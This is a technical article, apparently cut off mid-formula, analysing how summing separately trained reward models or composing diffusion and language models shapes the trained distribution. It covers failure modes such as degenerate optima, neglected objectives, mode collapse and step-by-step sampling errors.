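# What goes wrong when separately learned value objectives are summed together

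## How separate objectives become one sum

Summing rewards is a common way to train an AI system toward several goals at once. A developer builds one scorer for each quality the system should have, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, correct format or brevity. The developer then multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The training algorithm receives only the total and adjusts the system to raise it. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, describes this as the general practice when language models train on more than one reward.

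The scorers are often trained separately and on separate data. Each may be accurate about the quality it measures, yet their sum may still be highest for an output that nobody wanted. Whether that happens depends on how adding the scores affects the trained system's behaviour. Under the usual training method, at least in the ideal case, adding rewards is exactly equivalent to multiplying probabilities.

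### Reward models

A reward model is a learned function r(x, y) that gives a number to response y to prompt x. Its training data are usually comparisons: a person, or another AI system, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into numbers. It assumes that the chance of preferring response a to response b is

σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

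Two options with equal rewards have an even chance of being chosen. A lead of 2.2 gives the option with the higher reward a 90% chance, and a lead of 4.6 gives it a 99% chance. Training adjusts a neural network until its rewards make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the differences between rewards. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every reward leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. They trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, each on its own set of human comparisons. Their baseline, the ordinary practice they set out to improve, adds the two raw rewards.

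Some developers now use generative reward models, which are large language models that write out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an Nvidia language model, describes one and cites evidence that such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry models. They still produce numerical scores, which a developer can add to others.

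A recent example is the reward in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a paper on training language models to use software tools safely. It has the form

R = alignment + format − length penalty.

The alignment term scores safety from 0 to 3, using a judge model that compares whole sequences of reasoning and tool calls. The format term runs from 0 to 2 and depends only on whether the output has the correct tags, correctly placed. The length penalty is zero up to 400 tokens (word fragments) per turn and grows by one point for every further 400. A turn of 1,200 tokens therefore loses two points, which is equal to a perfect format score or two thirds of the alignment term's range. Somebody had to choose these trade-offs, and the sum applies them to every response.

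The Chinese AI company DeepSeek also summed rewards in the last reinforcement learning stage of its reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), adding a reasoning term, a general term and a term for staying in one language. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety too, but each general query comes from either the helpfulness dataset or the safety dataset, and only the matching model scores the response. No response is scored on both, so this design avoids summing the two objectives most likely to conflict.

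### The KL penalty and the product it produces

A model that trained on reward alone could drift toward any text that happens to score well, fluent or not. Developers therefore usually charge it for moving away from the base model π0, the model as it stood before reward training. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π‖π0), which is the average of log(π/π0) over the trained model's own outputs. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Writing R(x, y) = Σ w_i r_i(x, y) for the weighted sum of rewards, training tries to maximise

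J(π) = average of R under π − β · KL(π‖π0),

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the best possible π without calculus, using only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. In the present notation the argument runs as follows. Define a candidate distribution

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

in which Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R = β log(π*/π0) + β log Z. Put this expression for R into J, and the terms in π0 cancel:

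J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*).

The log Z term does not depend on π. The remaining term is optimal when it is zero, which happens only if π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula using a Lagrange multiplier, which is the more familiar method. Dymetman traces the formula to control theory in the 2000s and says that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it statistically, treating π0 as a prior belief about good text and the exponentiated reward as evidence.

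The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. With several rewards the optimum is therefore

π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · exp(w_1 r_1/β) · exp(w_2 r_2/β) · …

and each objective multiplies the base model's probabilities by a factor of its own. Suppose a user asks how to remove a wasps' nest, the base model has only three responses to choose from, and β and both weights equal 1. The last three columns below follow from the formula.

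| Response | Base model | Helpfulness reward | Harmlessness reward | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough but reckless | 50% | 2 | −1 | 86% | 5% | 24% |
| Useful and careful | 20% | 1 | 2 | 13% | 38% | 71% |
| Refusal | 30% | −2 | 2 | 1% | 57% | 5% |

For the careful response, the two factors are e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e² ≈ 7.39. Multiplying the base probability by both gives 4.02. The same calculation gives 1.36 for the reckless response and 0.30 for the refusal. The three values sum to Z = 5.68, so the careful response's final probability is 4.02/5.68, or 71%. Neither reward alone would have made it the most likely response. Halving β squares every factor and raises the careful response's probability to 95%.

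This operation also appears in research on energy-based models. An energy E(x) is a score that is low for suitable outputs and defines probabilities p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z. The normalising constant Z is the sum of exp(−E(x)) over every possible output, and text and images have far too many possible outputs to add up. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, show that multiplying two such distributions and renormalising is the same as adding their energies, and that the separate constants drop out. A weighted reward contributes an energy of −w_i r_i/β, which is added to the base model's energy. The weights behave like inverse temperatures, so a larger weight sharpens its component's preferences and a smaller one flattens them. Separately trained energies have no common scale, so someone has to choose the weights.

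A product of this kind resembles the word "and", since an output gets high probability most easily when every factor is high. But one very large factor can make up for a small one. Wang and colleagues give an example with two responses. The balanced one has a 90% chance of beating a reference response on each of two qualities, and the lopsided one has a 45% chance on one quality and 99% on the other. Both responses have Bradley–Terry rewards that total about 4.4 above the reference, so training on the sum gives the balanced response no advantage. Whether the sum amounts to "and" depends on further conditions about the rewards and how they relate.

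Real training only approaches π*. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO and GRPO, two widely used training algorithms, maximise approximations of J. The reference model can also change during training. For *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek set the penalty coefficient to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the newest version of the trained model every 400 steps. At β = 0.001, the formula would multiply the odds of a response by e¹⁰⁰⁰ for each extra point of reward. No training run gets near that, and GRPO rescales rewards within each group of sampled responses before using them. The identity is therefore a better guide to the direction in which a sum shifts the model than to where training stops.

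### Three places to add

In the derivation above, a developer sums the rewards and then trains one model on the total. A developer can instead train one model per reward and add the models' outputs during generation. For language models, this means adding the log-probabilities they assign to each possible next token. For diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step, it means adding their scores, the gradients of the log density that steer each step.

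Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) show in *PoEM* that if π1 and π2 are the exact optima for two rewards with the same base model π0 and the same β, then the optimum for the plain sum of those rewards is proportional to π1 · π2 / π0. Dividing by π0 is necessary because each trained model already contains the base model, which should count only once. If the rewards are summed with weights α_k, the exponent of π0 is 1 − Σα_k.

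This holds for whole responses, but adding log-probabilities token by token only approximates it, because each step renormalises over the next token alone. Diffusion models have a similar problem. Dai and Du note that adding scores at a given noise level does not give the score of the noised product.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested the approximation by training small language models on single rewards, combining them token by token, and comparing the result with models trained directly on the summed reward. When the rewards came from reward models, including a helpfulness and harmlessness pair, the combination achieved between 78% and 108% of the direct model's gain in reward. Its behaviour matched the direct model's less closely. For the helpfulness and harmlessness sums, the combination's KL distance from the directly trained model was typically still 58% of the base model's. With models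 trained offline on fixed pairs of responses, the combination was closer than the base model to the directly trained model in only 13 of 32 cases. Two systems can therefore get nearly the same total reward while behaving differently, and a developer who checks only the total would miss the difference.

Objectives can also be summed while an agent acts. An action value Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect after taking action a in situation s, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003), Russell and Zimdars proposed a design in which several subagents, each with its own reward function, send their action values to a central arbitrator, which takes the action with the largest sum. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves that the value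 of a weighted sum of rewards equals the same weighted sum of the separate values, provided that all of them assume the same future behaviour. Ordinary Q-learning breaks this condition, because each subagent values the future as though it alone would choose every later action. In Russell and Zimdars's design, this makes the agent as a whole behave suboptimally, whereas it behaves optimally if every subagent learns the value of the policy that the arbitrator actually follows.

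### Three ways for a sum to fail

Defining the failures exactly requires a standard for each objective. Let t_i be the lowest reward that counts as good on objective i, so a response satisfies the objective when r_i(x, y) ≥ t_i.

A degenerate optimum is an output or behaviour that maximises the combined objective but falls below the threshold t_i on every component i. For example, if three responses have rewards (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6), and the threshold for a good reward is 7 on both components, the third response has the highest total, 12, but is good on neither component.

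An objective is neglected when a model trained on the sum satisfies it about as often as if it had been left out, while satisfying another objective. The second condition excludes the (6, 6) case, where neither objective is satisfied and removing either one would leave it just as unsatisfied. Suppose correct answers score 10 points higher than wrong ones, and well-formatted answers score 0.01 points higher than badly formatted ones. At β = 1, the sum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000 and the odds of a well-formatted one by 1.01, so formatting is neglected. This can go unnoticed if correct answers happen to be well formatted anyway.

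Mode collapse occurs when a model concentrates on a few outputs even though many different outputs satisfy every objective. For example, a hundred jokes might all be funny enough, clean enough and equally likely under the base model, but one has a total reward 0.1 higher than the others. At β = 0.01, that joke takes 99.6% of the probability the hundred share. The model no longer produces unfunny or dirty jokes, but it produces the same good joke almost every time.

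If the hundred jokes had exactly the same score, π* would keep them in the base model's proportions, so the ideal optimum would not collapse, but a real model still might. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising average reward itself, which the KL penalty only opposes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies rewards that only mark an output as valid or invalid, adds that a neural network may be unable to represent the base model with its invalid outputs filtered out. When the penalty is weak, training then tends toward distributions that the network can represent and that score equally well, and these cover fewer and fewer of the valid outputs as β falls.

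## When adding objectives gives the intended result

A developer who adds rewards usually wants outputs that satisfy all of the objectives at once. Two arguments suggest that a sum will produce such outputs. In the argument from probability theory, each reward is evidence that an output meets a condition. In the argument from utility theory, the total represents the developer's preferences. Both arguments rest on premises that can fail, and experiments on image generation show what happens when they do.

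### Sums of set energies

In the idealised case, each objective is a perfect classifier. Let A be the set of helpful responses and B the set of harmless ones. Dai and Du define an energy E_A that is 0 for outputs in A and a large constant C for all others, and they define E_B the same way for B. The sum E_A + E_B is 0 where the sets overlap and at least C everywhere else, so an output with the lowest possible energy is both helpful and harmless.

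This works because neither energy can fall below zero. An output outside B gets a penalty of C, which E_A cannot offset however helpful the output is. At least one response must also be both helpful and harmless. Otherwise, every response has an energy of at least C, and the sum ranks a helpful but harmful response and a harmless but unhelpful one equally.

C also has to be large enough when a model samples from the distribution instead of searching for the minimum. Suppose one in a million of the base model's responses lies in the overlap and all the others violate one requirement. With C = 10, the penalty divides the weight of each violating response by about 22,000, but about 98% of samples still violate a requirement. With C = 20, about 0.2% do. The penalty has to be larger when fully satisfactory outputs are rarer.

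Learned rewards rarely have this form. A Bradley–Terry reward model gives graded scores with no upper limit, so adding them needs a different justification.

### The argument from Bayes' rule

Let c_i be the event that a response y meets condition i. The developer wants the base model's distribution narrowed to responses for which every condition holds, p(y|c_1, …, c_n). (The prompt stays fixed throughout, so the notation leaves it out.) Dai and Du's derivation has three steps:

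1. By Bayes' rule, p(y|c_1, …, c_n) is proportional to p(y) · p(c_1, …, c_n|y), where p(y) is the base model.
2. If the conditions are independent of one another given the response, the second factor splits into p(c_1|y) · … · p(c_n|y).
3. By Bayes' rule again, each p(c_i|y) is proportional to p(y|c_i)/p(y).

The target is therefore proportional to p(y) multiplied by the ratio p(y|c_i)/p(y) for each condition c_i. Its energy is E(y) plus the sum of the differences E(y|c_i) − E(y).

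The optimum π* for a summed reward has the same form as the product in step 2, and the two coincide exactly when w_i r_i/β equals log p(c_i|y) plus a constant. This is a demanding requirement for rewards. A log probability cannot exceed 0, so it cannot rise further once a response is certain to meet the condition, but a Bradley–Terry reward can keep rising long after a response has met any reasonable standard. Dai and Du make a similar point about energies learned by regression or margin-based training. These energies are not log-densities, so Dai and Du recommend reading the sum as an objective to minimise, not as a product of distributions.

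The independence premise requires only that the objectives be independent given the response, so helpfulness and harmlessness can still be strongly correlated across responses. Conditional independence always holds when the output determines whether each condition is met. For example, a response's text determines both whether it has valid tags and whether it has fewer than 400 tokens, so once the text is known, neither fact adds information about the other.

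Noisy judgements can break the premise that the objectives are independent. Suppose a rater judges whether responses are helpful and harmless, and both verdicts on response A depend on the rater's mood, so A passes both tests 50% of the time and fails both the other 50%. Response B passes each test 60% of the time, independently, so it passes both 36% of the time. Multiplying the separate chances gives 25% for A and 36% for B, which wrongly ranks B higher. Two reward models that both penalise rudeness cause a similar problem, because the product counts one shortcoming twice.

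The formula also counts the base model only once. The table reuses the wasps' nest example, with illustrative probabilities instead of rewards. The last column shows the result of multiplying p(y|helpful) by p(y|harmless) without dividing by the base model.

| Response | Base model | Chance of being helpful | Chance of being harmless | Base counted once | Base counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
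| Thorough but reckless | 50% | 90% | 10% | 21% | 39% |
| Useful and careful | 20% | 80% | 95% | 72% | 53% |
| Refusal | 30% | 5% | 95% | 7% | 7% |

The reckless response nearly doubles its share only because the base model already favoured it, and each further condition would count that preference again. Training one model on the summed reward avoids this error, but separately trained models can be combined correctly only if they share a base model that can be divided out. In *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) added the scores of one diffusion model under different descriptions, and had limited success combining models trained on different datasets.

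The remaining requirement is that each component is accurate on the outputs the combination makes likely. Separate training is attractive because it needs examples of each quality but not of every combination. Ten qualities with three levels each need 30 component distributions, while a single joint model has to be trained on enough of the 59,049 combinations. But each component's training data may include few examples that have all the desired qualities. A harmlessness reward model trained mostly on comparisons between refusals and harmful answers may be unreliable on detailed, useful, harmless answers, which are the responses the sum is supposed to favour.

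Accuracy can fall quickly as conditions are added. Liu and colleagues trained a model on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with simple coloured objects. Each training image had one to five objects and a label for the position of one of them. They then requested objects at one, two or three positions by adding the corresponding score differences. A classifier checked 5,000 generated images in each setting and counted an image as correct only if it contained every requested object. Accuracy was 86% for one position, 59% for two and 31% for three. If each position had failed independently at the single-position rate, accuracy would have been 75% for two and 65% for three, so the errors of the single components don't explain the whole decline. The method was still much more accurate than the strongest alternative tested, an earlier energy-based model, which fell from 71% to 28% to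 7%.

### The argument from utility theory

A developer may intend the rewards to express how much each quality is worth, rather than to be log-probabilities, and use training to raise their average. Whether adding the rewards gives the intended result then depends on whether the developer's preferences are additive, meaning that the value of an outcome is u_1(helpfulness) + u_2(harmlessness) for some pair of functions u_1 and u_2.

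Adding objectives gives the intended result under *additive independence*, which requires that preferences between gambles depend only on the separate odds for each attribute, and not on which levels occur together. *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965) introduced a definition of this kind, based on indifference between special pairs of gambles, and proved that it implies an additive utility function. The converse also holds, because the average of a sum depends only on the separate odds of its terms. The paper also observed that most procedures for rating people and products on several criteria rely on independence, often as an unstated assumption.

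Preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness can easily violate this condition. Compare two assistants:

- Half of assistant 1's responses are helpful and harmless, and the other half are unhelpful and harmful.
- Half of assistant 2's responses are helpful and harmful, and the other half are unhelpful and harmless.

Both assistants are helpful half the time and harmless half the time, so an additive utility function must rate them equally. If the developer values a helpful, harmless response at 10, a harmless refusal at 4, and any harmful response at 0 however helpful it is, assistant 1 averages 5 and assistant 2 averages 2. No pair of functions u_1 and u_2 can reproduce these values, since additivity would require 10 + 0 to equal 0 + 4. Many developers would go further and rate expert help with a poisoning below a botched attempt at such help. Helpfulness would then raise the value of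 harmless responses and lower the value of harmful ones.

*Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) uses the term *attribute dominance* for preferences under which an outcome has the lowest possible utility whenever one attribute, such as health or consumption, is at its minimum. The utility function is a product if every attribute is dominant and a sum of products if only some are. The developer's values above are the second case. They equal 4s + 6sh, where s is 1 for a harmless response, h is 1 for a helpful one, and each is 0 otherwise. A plain sum of separate functions would lack the 6sh term.

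For graded attributes, an additive value function with fixed weights also applies the same rate of exchange between two attributes at every level of both. Abbas objects that the amount of money that would make up for a loss of breathable air depends on how much air is left. By the same reasoning, a large gain in usefulness might justify a small lapse in safety when a response is otherwise very safe, but not when it is already dangerous. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (1971) derived more general utility functions from weaker independence conditions, with the additive form as a special case.

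A sum of reward models can still express interactions if one of the models has learned them. A harmlessness model scores the whole response, so it can penalise an expert poison recipe more heavily than a botched one. In the example, let the helpfulness reward be 6 for helpful responses and 0 otherwise. Let the harmlessness reward be 4 for harmless responses, 0 for unhelpful harmful ones and −6 for helpful harmful ones. The totals are exactly 10 for helpful harmless responses, 4 for unhelpful harmless ones and 0 for both kinds of harmful response. Whether a real reward model contains such an interaction depends on its training data. A model can learn about severity from comparisons between mildly and severely harmful responses, but not from labels that only distinguish harmful from harmless.

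The reward means different things in the two arguments. If a response almost certainly violates a condition, its reward should be close to minus infinity under the Bayesian reading, but should reflect how bad the violation is under the utility reading. A developer needs only one of the arguments to hold, but has to know which one the rewards are meant to satisfy.

### Why two one-object models do not make two objects

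Conditioning can only select from what the base distribution already contains. In *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) apply this to combinations that no component has produced. Their running example uses two distributions over CLEVR images. Every image from p_1 has a single object in the lower left corner, and every image from p_2 has a single object in the upper right. The aim is to generate an image with both objects.

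The simple product p_1 · p_2 cannot produce an image with both objects, because it is zero wherever either factor is zero and neither component ever generates two objects. The geometric mean has the same zeros. So does the Bayesian formula p(x|c_1) · p(x|c_2)/p(x), even though it is derived by conditioning on both objects being present, which seems to be exactly what is wanted. If the unconditional distribution p(x) contains only one-object images, the event "both objects are present" has probability zero, so conditioning on it is undefined.

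A small calculation by Bradley and colleagues shows what the formula produces instead when a little noise makes everything possible. Let x be a list of n numbers, one for each position, where 1 means that an object is present and 0 that it is absent. Component i puts a 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else, plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². The desired result is a 1 at every position. Since no position is special, it is enough to consider lists with the same value α throughout. Each component gives such a list a density proportional to

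exp(−(nα² − 2α + 1)/2σ²),

and so does the unconditional distribution, which is the average of the components. Every ratio p_i/p therefore equals 1, and the whole combination reduces to the unconditional distribution. Its peak along this line is at α = 1/n. A request for four objects yields a quarter of an object at each of four positions.

The same components give the intended result if the calculation divides by an empty background, with zeros at every position, instead of the unconditional average. Each ratio is then proportional to exp((2α − 1)/2σ²). Multiplying the background by all n ratios gives exp(−n(α − 1)²/2σ²), which peaks at α = 1.

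### Projective composition

If neither the product nor Bayes' rule defines a successful combination here, we need another criterion. Bradley and colleagues argue that a good combination depends both on the components and on which aspect of each someone chooses to keep. For example, in an image of a dog in the style of an oil painting, the dog model should supply the subject and the painting model the style.

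Their definition assigns each component p_i a function Π_i that extracts the relevant aspect of an image. A distribution p̂ is a *projective composition* if, for every i, Π_i(x) has the same distribution when x comes from p̂ as when x comes from p_i. In the dog example, the subjects in the combined images must be distributed like those of the dog model, and the styles like those of the painting model. The definition doesn't specify how to build p̂. Many distributions may satisfy it, or none, and p̂ may consist entirely of images that no component could generate.

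The rule they analyse is the one from the Bayesian derivation, with any background distribution p_b in the role of the base:

p̂(x) ∝ p_b(x) · [p_1(x)/p_b(x)] · [p_2(x)/p_b(x)] · …

They prove that it gives a projective composition when the distributions are *factorised conditionals*. This means that the coordinates of x, such as the pixels of an image, split into separate blocks M_b, M_1, …, M_k with the following properties:

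- Under the background p_b, all the blocks are independent of one another.
- Under component p_i, block M_i is independent of everything outside it.
- Outside block M_i, component p_i has the same distribution as the background.

In other words, drawing from p_i amounts to drawing from the background and then overwriting block M_i.

The proof uses the fact that p_i and p_b agree outside M_i, so those factors cancel in the ratio p_i/p_b, which then depends only on the pixels inside M_i. Multiplying the background by this ratio replaces the background's distribution for that block with the component's and leaves the rest unchanged. After all k multiplications, each block follows its own component and M_b still follows the background. Diffusion noise affects each pixel independently, so this structure holds at every noise level, and an ordinary diffusion sampler draws correctly from the combination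 even if the locations of the blocks are unknown.

Style isn't confined to one block of pixels, so Bradley and colleagues extend the result to hidden features. If some smooth, invertible transformation of the image produces features that factorise, the same rule combines those features correctly, without anyone having to find the transformation. This guarantees that the combined distribution is correct, but adding scores step by step may still fail to sample from it.

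### Experiments with objects, colours and subjects

Bradley and colleagues tested the theory by trying to place up to nine objects at chosen positions in CLEVR scenes. They varied the components and the background, and they report sample images rather than success rates.

| Each component shows | Background | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One object at a fixed position | Empty scene | Works for several objects, then degrades |
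| One object at a fixed position | One object at a random position | Fails, often with no objects at all |
| One object at a fixed position and up to four others at random | One to five objects at random | Works beyond five objects, with artefacts at high numbers |

The empty scene nearly satisfies the conditions because each component differs from it only around one position. Shadows and overlaps between objects break the independence, and they matter more as the scene fills up. The second setting uses the same components and changes only the background, so its failure is due to the base. In the samples, as in the calculation above, conditioning on several positions does not produce several objects when the base never contains more than one.

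Bradley and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian formula often works with text-to-image models partly because large collections of photographs are cluttered, meaning that their scenes contain many nearly independent objects. The unconditional distribution then looks much like a background in which each position is filled or empty at random. In a simplified model where each of n positions holds an object with probability q, the mean squared relative difference between the unconditional distribution and the ideal background is (1 − q)/(nq), which shrinks as n grows.

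Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *OOD Generalization as a Bifurcation Problem*, report error counts for a case with natural blocks. They trained models to draw two handwritten digits side by side, using only some of the possible pairs, then requested 300 images of each of eight pairs left out of training. A diffusion model made 323 errors when given both labels at once, and 171 when its separate predictions for the left and right digits were added. With flow matching, a related way of generating images, adding the predictions reduced the errors from 158 to 99. The sum generalised better than joint conditioning, which was trained on only certain combinations of digits. The task suits addition unusually well because the two labels govern different halves of the image.

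Objects of different colours are not spatially separated in this way, and the results depend on the pair. In Bradley and colleagues' experiment, yellow objects combined successfully with blue, cyan and magenta ones, but not with brown, grey, green or red ones. The histograms of pixel values suggest that yellow objects stand out from the grey background only in the blue channel, and so combine with colours that leave that channel close to the background. In a simpler test with coloured squares, red, green and blue combined with one another, but red and yellow, which both use the red channel, produced only a single yellow square.

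The same contrast appears with a large text-to-image model. Combining "photo of a dog" with "photo, with red hat" gave a dog in a red hat, but combining it with "photo of a horse" gave an unexpected result instead of the two animals. Both combinations used the same background and sampling method. According to Bradley and colleagues, the results differed because a hat and a dog are largely separate features of a photograph, whereas "dog" and "horse" both specify its subject.

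Liu and colleagues had reported similar failures three years earlier. Combining a bird and a flower produced a single bird-shaped object with a flower's colours, and combining a dog and a sofa produced a sofa-shaped object with a dog's fur. This usually happened when both objects were in the centre of the image, where both components would generate the same pixels. Placing the objects in different parts of the image often prevents this conflict. Bradley and colleagues note that many of the successful combinations, such as a horse with a field of yellow flowers, put one element in the foreground and the other in the background.

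### Which alignment objectives are separable

*PoEM* combines models trained on single rewards using the same rule that Bradley and colleagues analyse, with π0 as the background. Their cancellation argument therefore covers language models too, provided that responses have independent aspects under the base model and that each reward depends on only one of them. In that case, the sum shapes each aspect just as its own reward would have done alone. Real responses and rewards may not meet these conditions, and where they don't, the argument applies only by analogy.

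In the wasps' nest example from the previous section, summing the rewards preserves the effect of a format reward but weakens the effect of the harmlessness reward. Suppose half of the base model's responses have correct tags, regardless of content, and the format reward gives 2 points for them. At β = 1, training on the format reward alone raises this share to 88%. Adding the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards leaves it at 88%, because they multiply the probabilities of tagged and untagged responses by the same factors. Training on harmlessness alone makes 95% of responses harmless, counting both the careful response and the refusal. Adding the helpfulness reward lowers this to 76%, because it also affects the choice between those responses and the reckless one.

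Format and content are like a style and a subject, in that a developer can often change one and leave the other almost as it was. The same is true of the choice of language and the soundness of an argument, or a polite tone and a correct calculation. Helpfulness and harmlessness on a dangerous request are more like a dog and a horse, because both rewards affect the same decision about what information to disclose. This may also be true of candour and kindness in criticism of someone's work, and of completeness and brevity.

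Whether two objectives are separable probably also depends on the prompt. Almost any answer to a request for a lasagne recipe is harmless, so adding the harmlessness reward barely affects which answer is chosen. The same two reward models can conflict over every sentence when the request concerns explosives. An average over all prompts could therefore make the objectives look separable even if they conflict on exactly the prompts for which the developer added the second one.

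Language models are also better suited to summing than the one-object image models, because they give some probability to every possible text, including responses that satisfy all the objectives. Such responses may still be extremely rare. If the base model almost never writes criticism that is both candid and kind, the rewards have little to amplify, and responses that are only candid or only kind may dominate, as in the one-in-a-million example above.

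A developer could use the definition of projective composition to test whether objectives are separable. They would train one model on each reward and another on the sum, with the same base model, weights and β, and then measure each quality separately. If the objectives are separable, the model trained on the sum should format its answers correctly as often as the format-only model and get them right as often as the correctness-only model. If it does worse on either, that would be evidence of entanglement, provided every training run came close to the optimum. Comparing the results for each type of prompt would show where the entanglement occurs.

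Another test is to recombine aspects of different responses. Wang, Anand and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unsupervised Decomposition and Recombination with Discriminator-Driven Diffusion Models*, using artificial data built from three hidden factors. They scrambled the factors together, swapped parts of the scrambled codes between examples, and measured how far the results lay from real data. The average squared distance was 3.99 for real examples and 7.64 for recombined ones. They then trained a new coding of the data against a discriminator, a network that tries to tell recombined examples from ordinary ones. The recombined examples' distance fell to 4.10, and the average correlation between the sizes of the code's parts fell from 0.21 to 0.04. Separability could therefore be measured, and in this case improved, even though the new coding did not have to recover the original factors.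 An equivalent test for rewards would rewrite a response's tone while preserving its content, and check whether the content score changes.

These tests measure the structure of responses, not whether the developer's preferences are additive. To test the preferences, a developer could show people the two assistants described earlier, with equal rates of helpfulness and harmlessness but different pairings of the two, and ask which they would rather deploy. A consistent preference for either assistant would violate additive independence. No weighted sum of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score could represent that preference if each score depended only on its own quality.

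## Why adding models step by step can miss the intended combination

A combination of models can fail because its formula describes a distribution nobody wants, or because the formula is right but the sampling procedure draws from a different distribution. The quarter-objects in the previous section are a failure of the first kind. The combined distribution peaks at them, so even a perfect sampler would produce them.

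With language models, a developer can often tell whether a bad output is due to the sampler or to the formula for combining the models by multiplying the probabilities that the component models give to the finished output. An exact sampler would produce outputs in proportion to this product. The sampler is therefore at fault if a bad output appears more often than a good one despite having a smaller product, and the formula is at fault if the bad output has the larger product.

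This kind of sampling error arises when a developer trains models separately and adds their outputs during generation. Training a single model on a summed reward avoids it because the reward models score complete responses.

### Adding noise before multiplying

At each noise level, a diffusion model should follow the score of the target distribution with that much noise added. For a product of two models, this means multiplying the distributions and then adding noise. Summing the two models' scores reverses the order, because each score already describes a noised distribution.

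A one-dimensional example shows the size of the error. Let both models (often called experts) be normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. Each density is proportional to exp(−x²/2), so the product is proportional to exp(−x²), which is a normal distribution with variance 0.5. Adding noise of variance t raises the product's variance to 0.5 + t. A normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v has the score −x/v, so the correct score for the noised product is −x/(0.5 + t). Each noised expert has variance 1 + t, so their scores sum to −2x/(1 + t).

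| Noise variance t | Sum of the two scores | Correct score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2x | −2x |
| 1 | −x | −0.67x |
| 9 | −0.2x | −0.11x |
| 99 | −0.02x | −0.01x |

The summed score matches the correct score only when there is no noise. At high noise levels, the sum pulls samples towards the centre almost twice as hard as it should, and having the correct score at the end doesn't correct the error. For a long run with small steps, solving the equations shows that the standard random sampler ends with a variance of 1/3 instead of 1/2. The deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise along the way, ends with a variance close to zero, so its samples are nearly identical.

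Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, give the general form of the error. Write q_1 and q_2 for the two distributions and k(x_t|x_0) for the chance that noise turns the clean image x_0 into x_t. The correct score is the gradient of

log ∫ q_1(x_0) q_2(x_0) k(x_t|x_0) dx_0,

but the summed score is the gradient of

log [∫ q_1(x_0) k(x_t|x_0) dx_0 · ∫ q_2(x_0) k(x_t|x_0) dx_0].

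The integral of a product is generally different from the product of the integrals.

Hamidieh and colleagues derive the missing term for experts whose weights add up to one. A diffusion model in effect estimates the clean image behind each noisy image x_t. The correct estimate for the combination is the weighted sum of the experts' estimates plus σ²∇log Z(x_t), where σ² is the noise variance. Z(x_t) equals 1 if the experts agree completely about which clean images could lie behind x_t, and is smaller if they disagree. The missing term therefore steers samples towards noisy images on which the experts agree. It shrinks as the noise decreases, and it is exactly zero for normal distributions with the same covariance, so two N(0, 1) experts with weights of one half would combine without error.

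Without this term, a sample can settle in the wrong region. Suppose two experts each have two narrow peaks. Expert 1 has half its probability at 0 and half at 100, while expert 2 has 90% at 1 and 10% at 100. Their product lies almost entirely at 100, the only peak they share. But under noise with a standard deviation of 10, the peaks at 0 and 1 merge, and the product of the noised experts is about nine times as high near 0 and 1 as at 100. A sample that settles there is stuck between two peaks that no longer overlap once the noise has faded.

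### Dead ends in text

Language models can make the same mistake from left to right. Suppose two experts write sequences of two tokens.

| Sequence | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ax | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| az | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| by | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Only "by" is possible under both experts, so multiplying their probabilities for whole sequences and renormalising always gives "by". Multiplying token by token instead gives "a" as the first token 90% of the time, because the products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for "a" and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for "b". After "a", expert 1 allows only "x" and expert 2 allows only "z", so no continuation is possible under both.

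Real language models give every token some probability, so generation carries on past the dead end. Suppose each expert gives its most likely second token 98% and the other two 1% each. After "a", the products are 0.0098 for "x", 0.0098 for "z" and 0.0001 for "y". These renormalise to about 50%, 50% and 0.5%, so the output nearly always has a second token to which one expert gave only 1%. If the experts' probabilities were multiplied over whole sequences instead, the output would start with "b" 84% of the time.

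The general relation is

p_1(y) · p_2(y) = q(y) · Z_1 · Z_2 · …,

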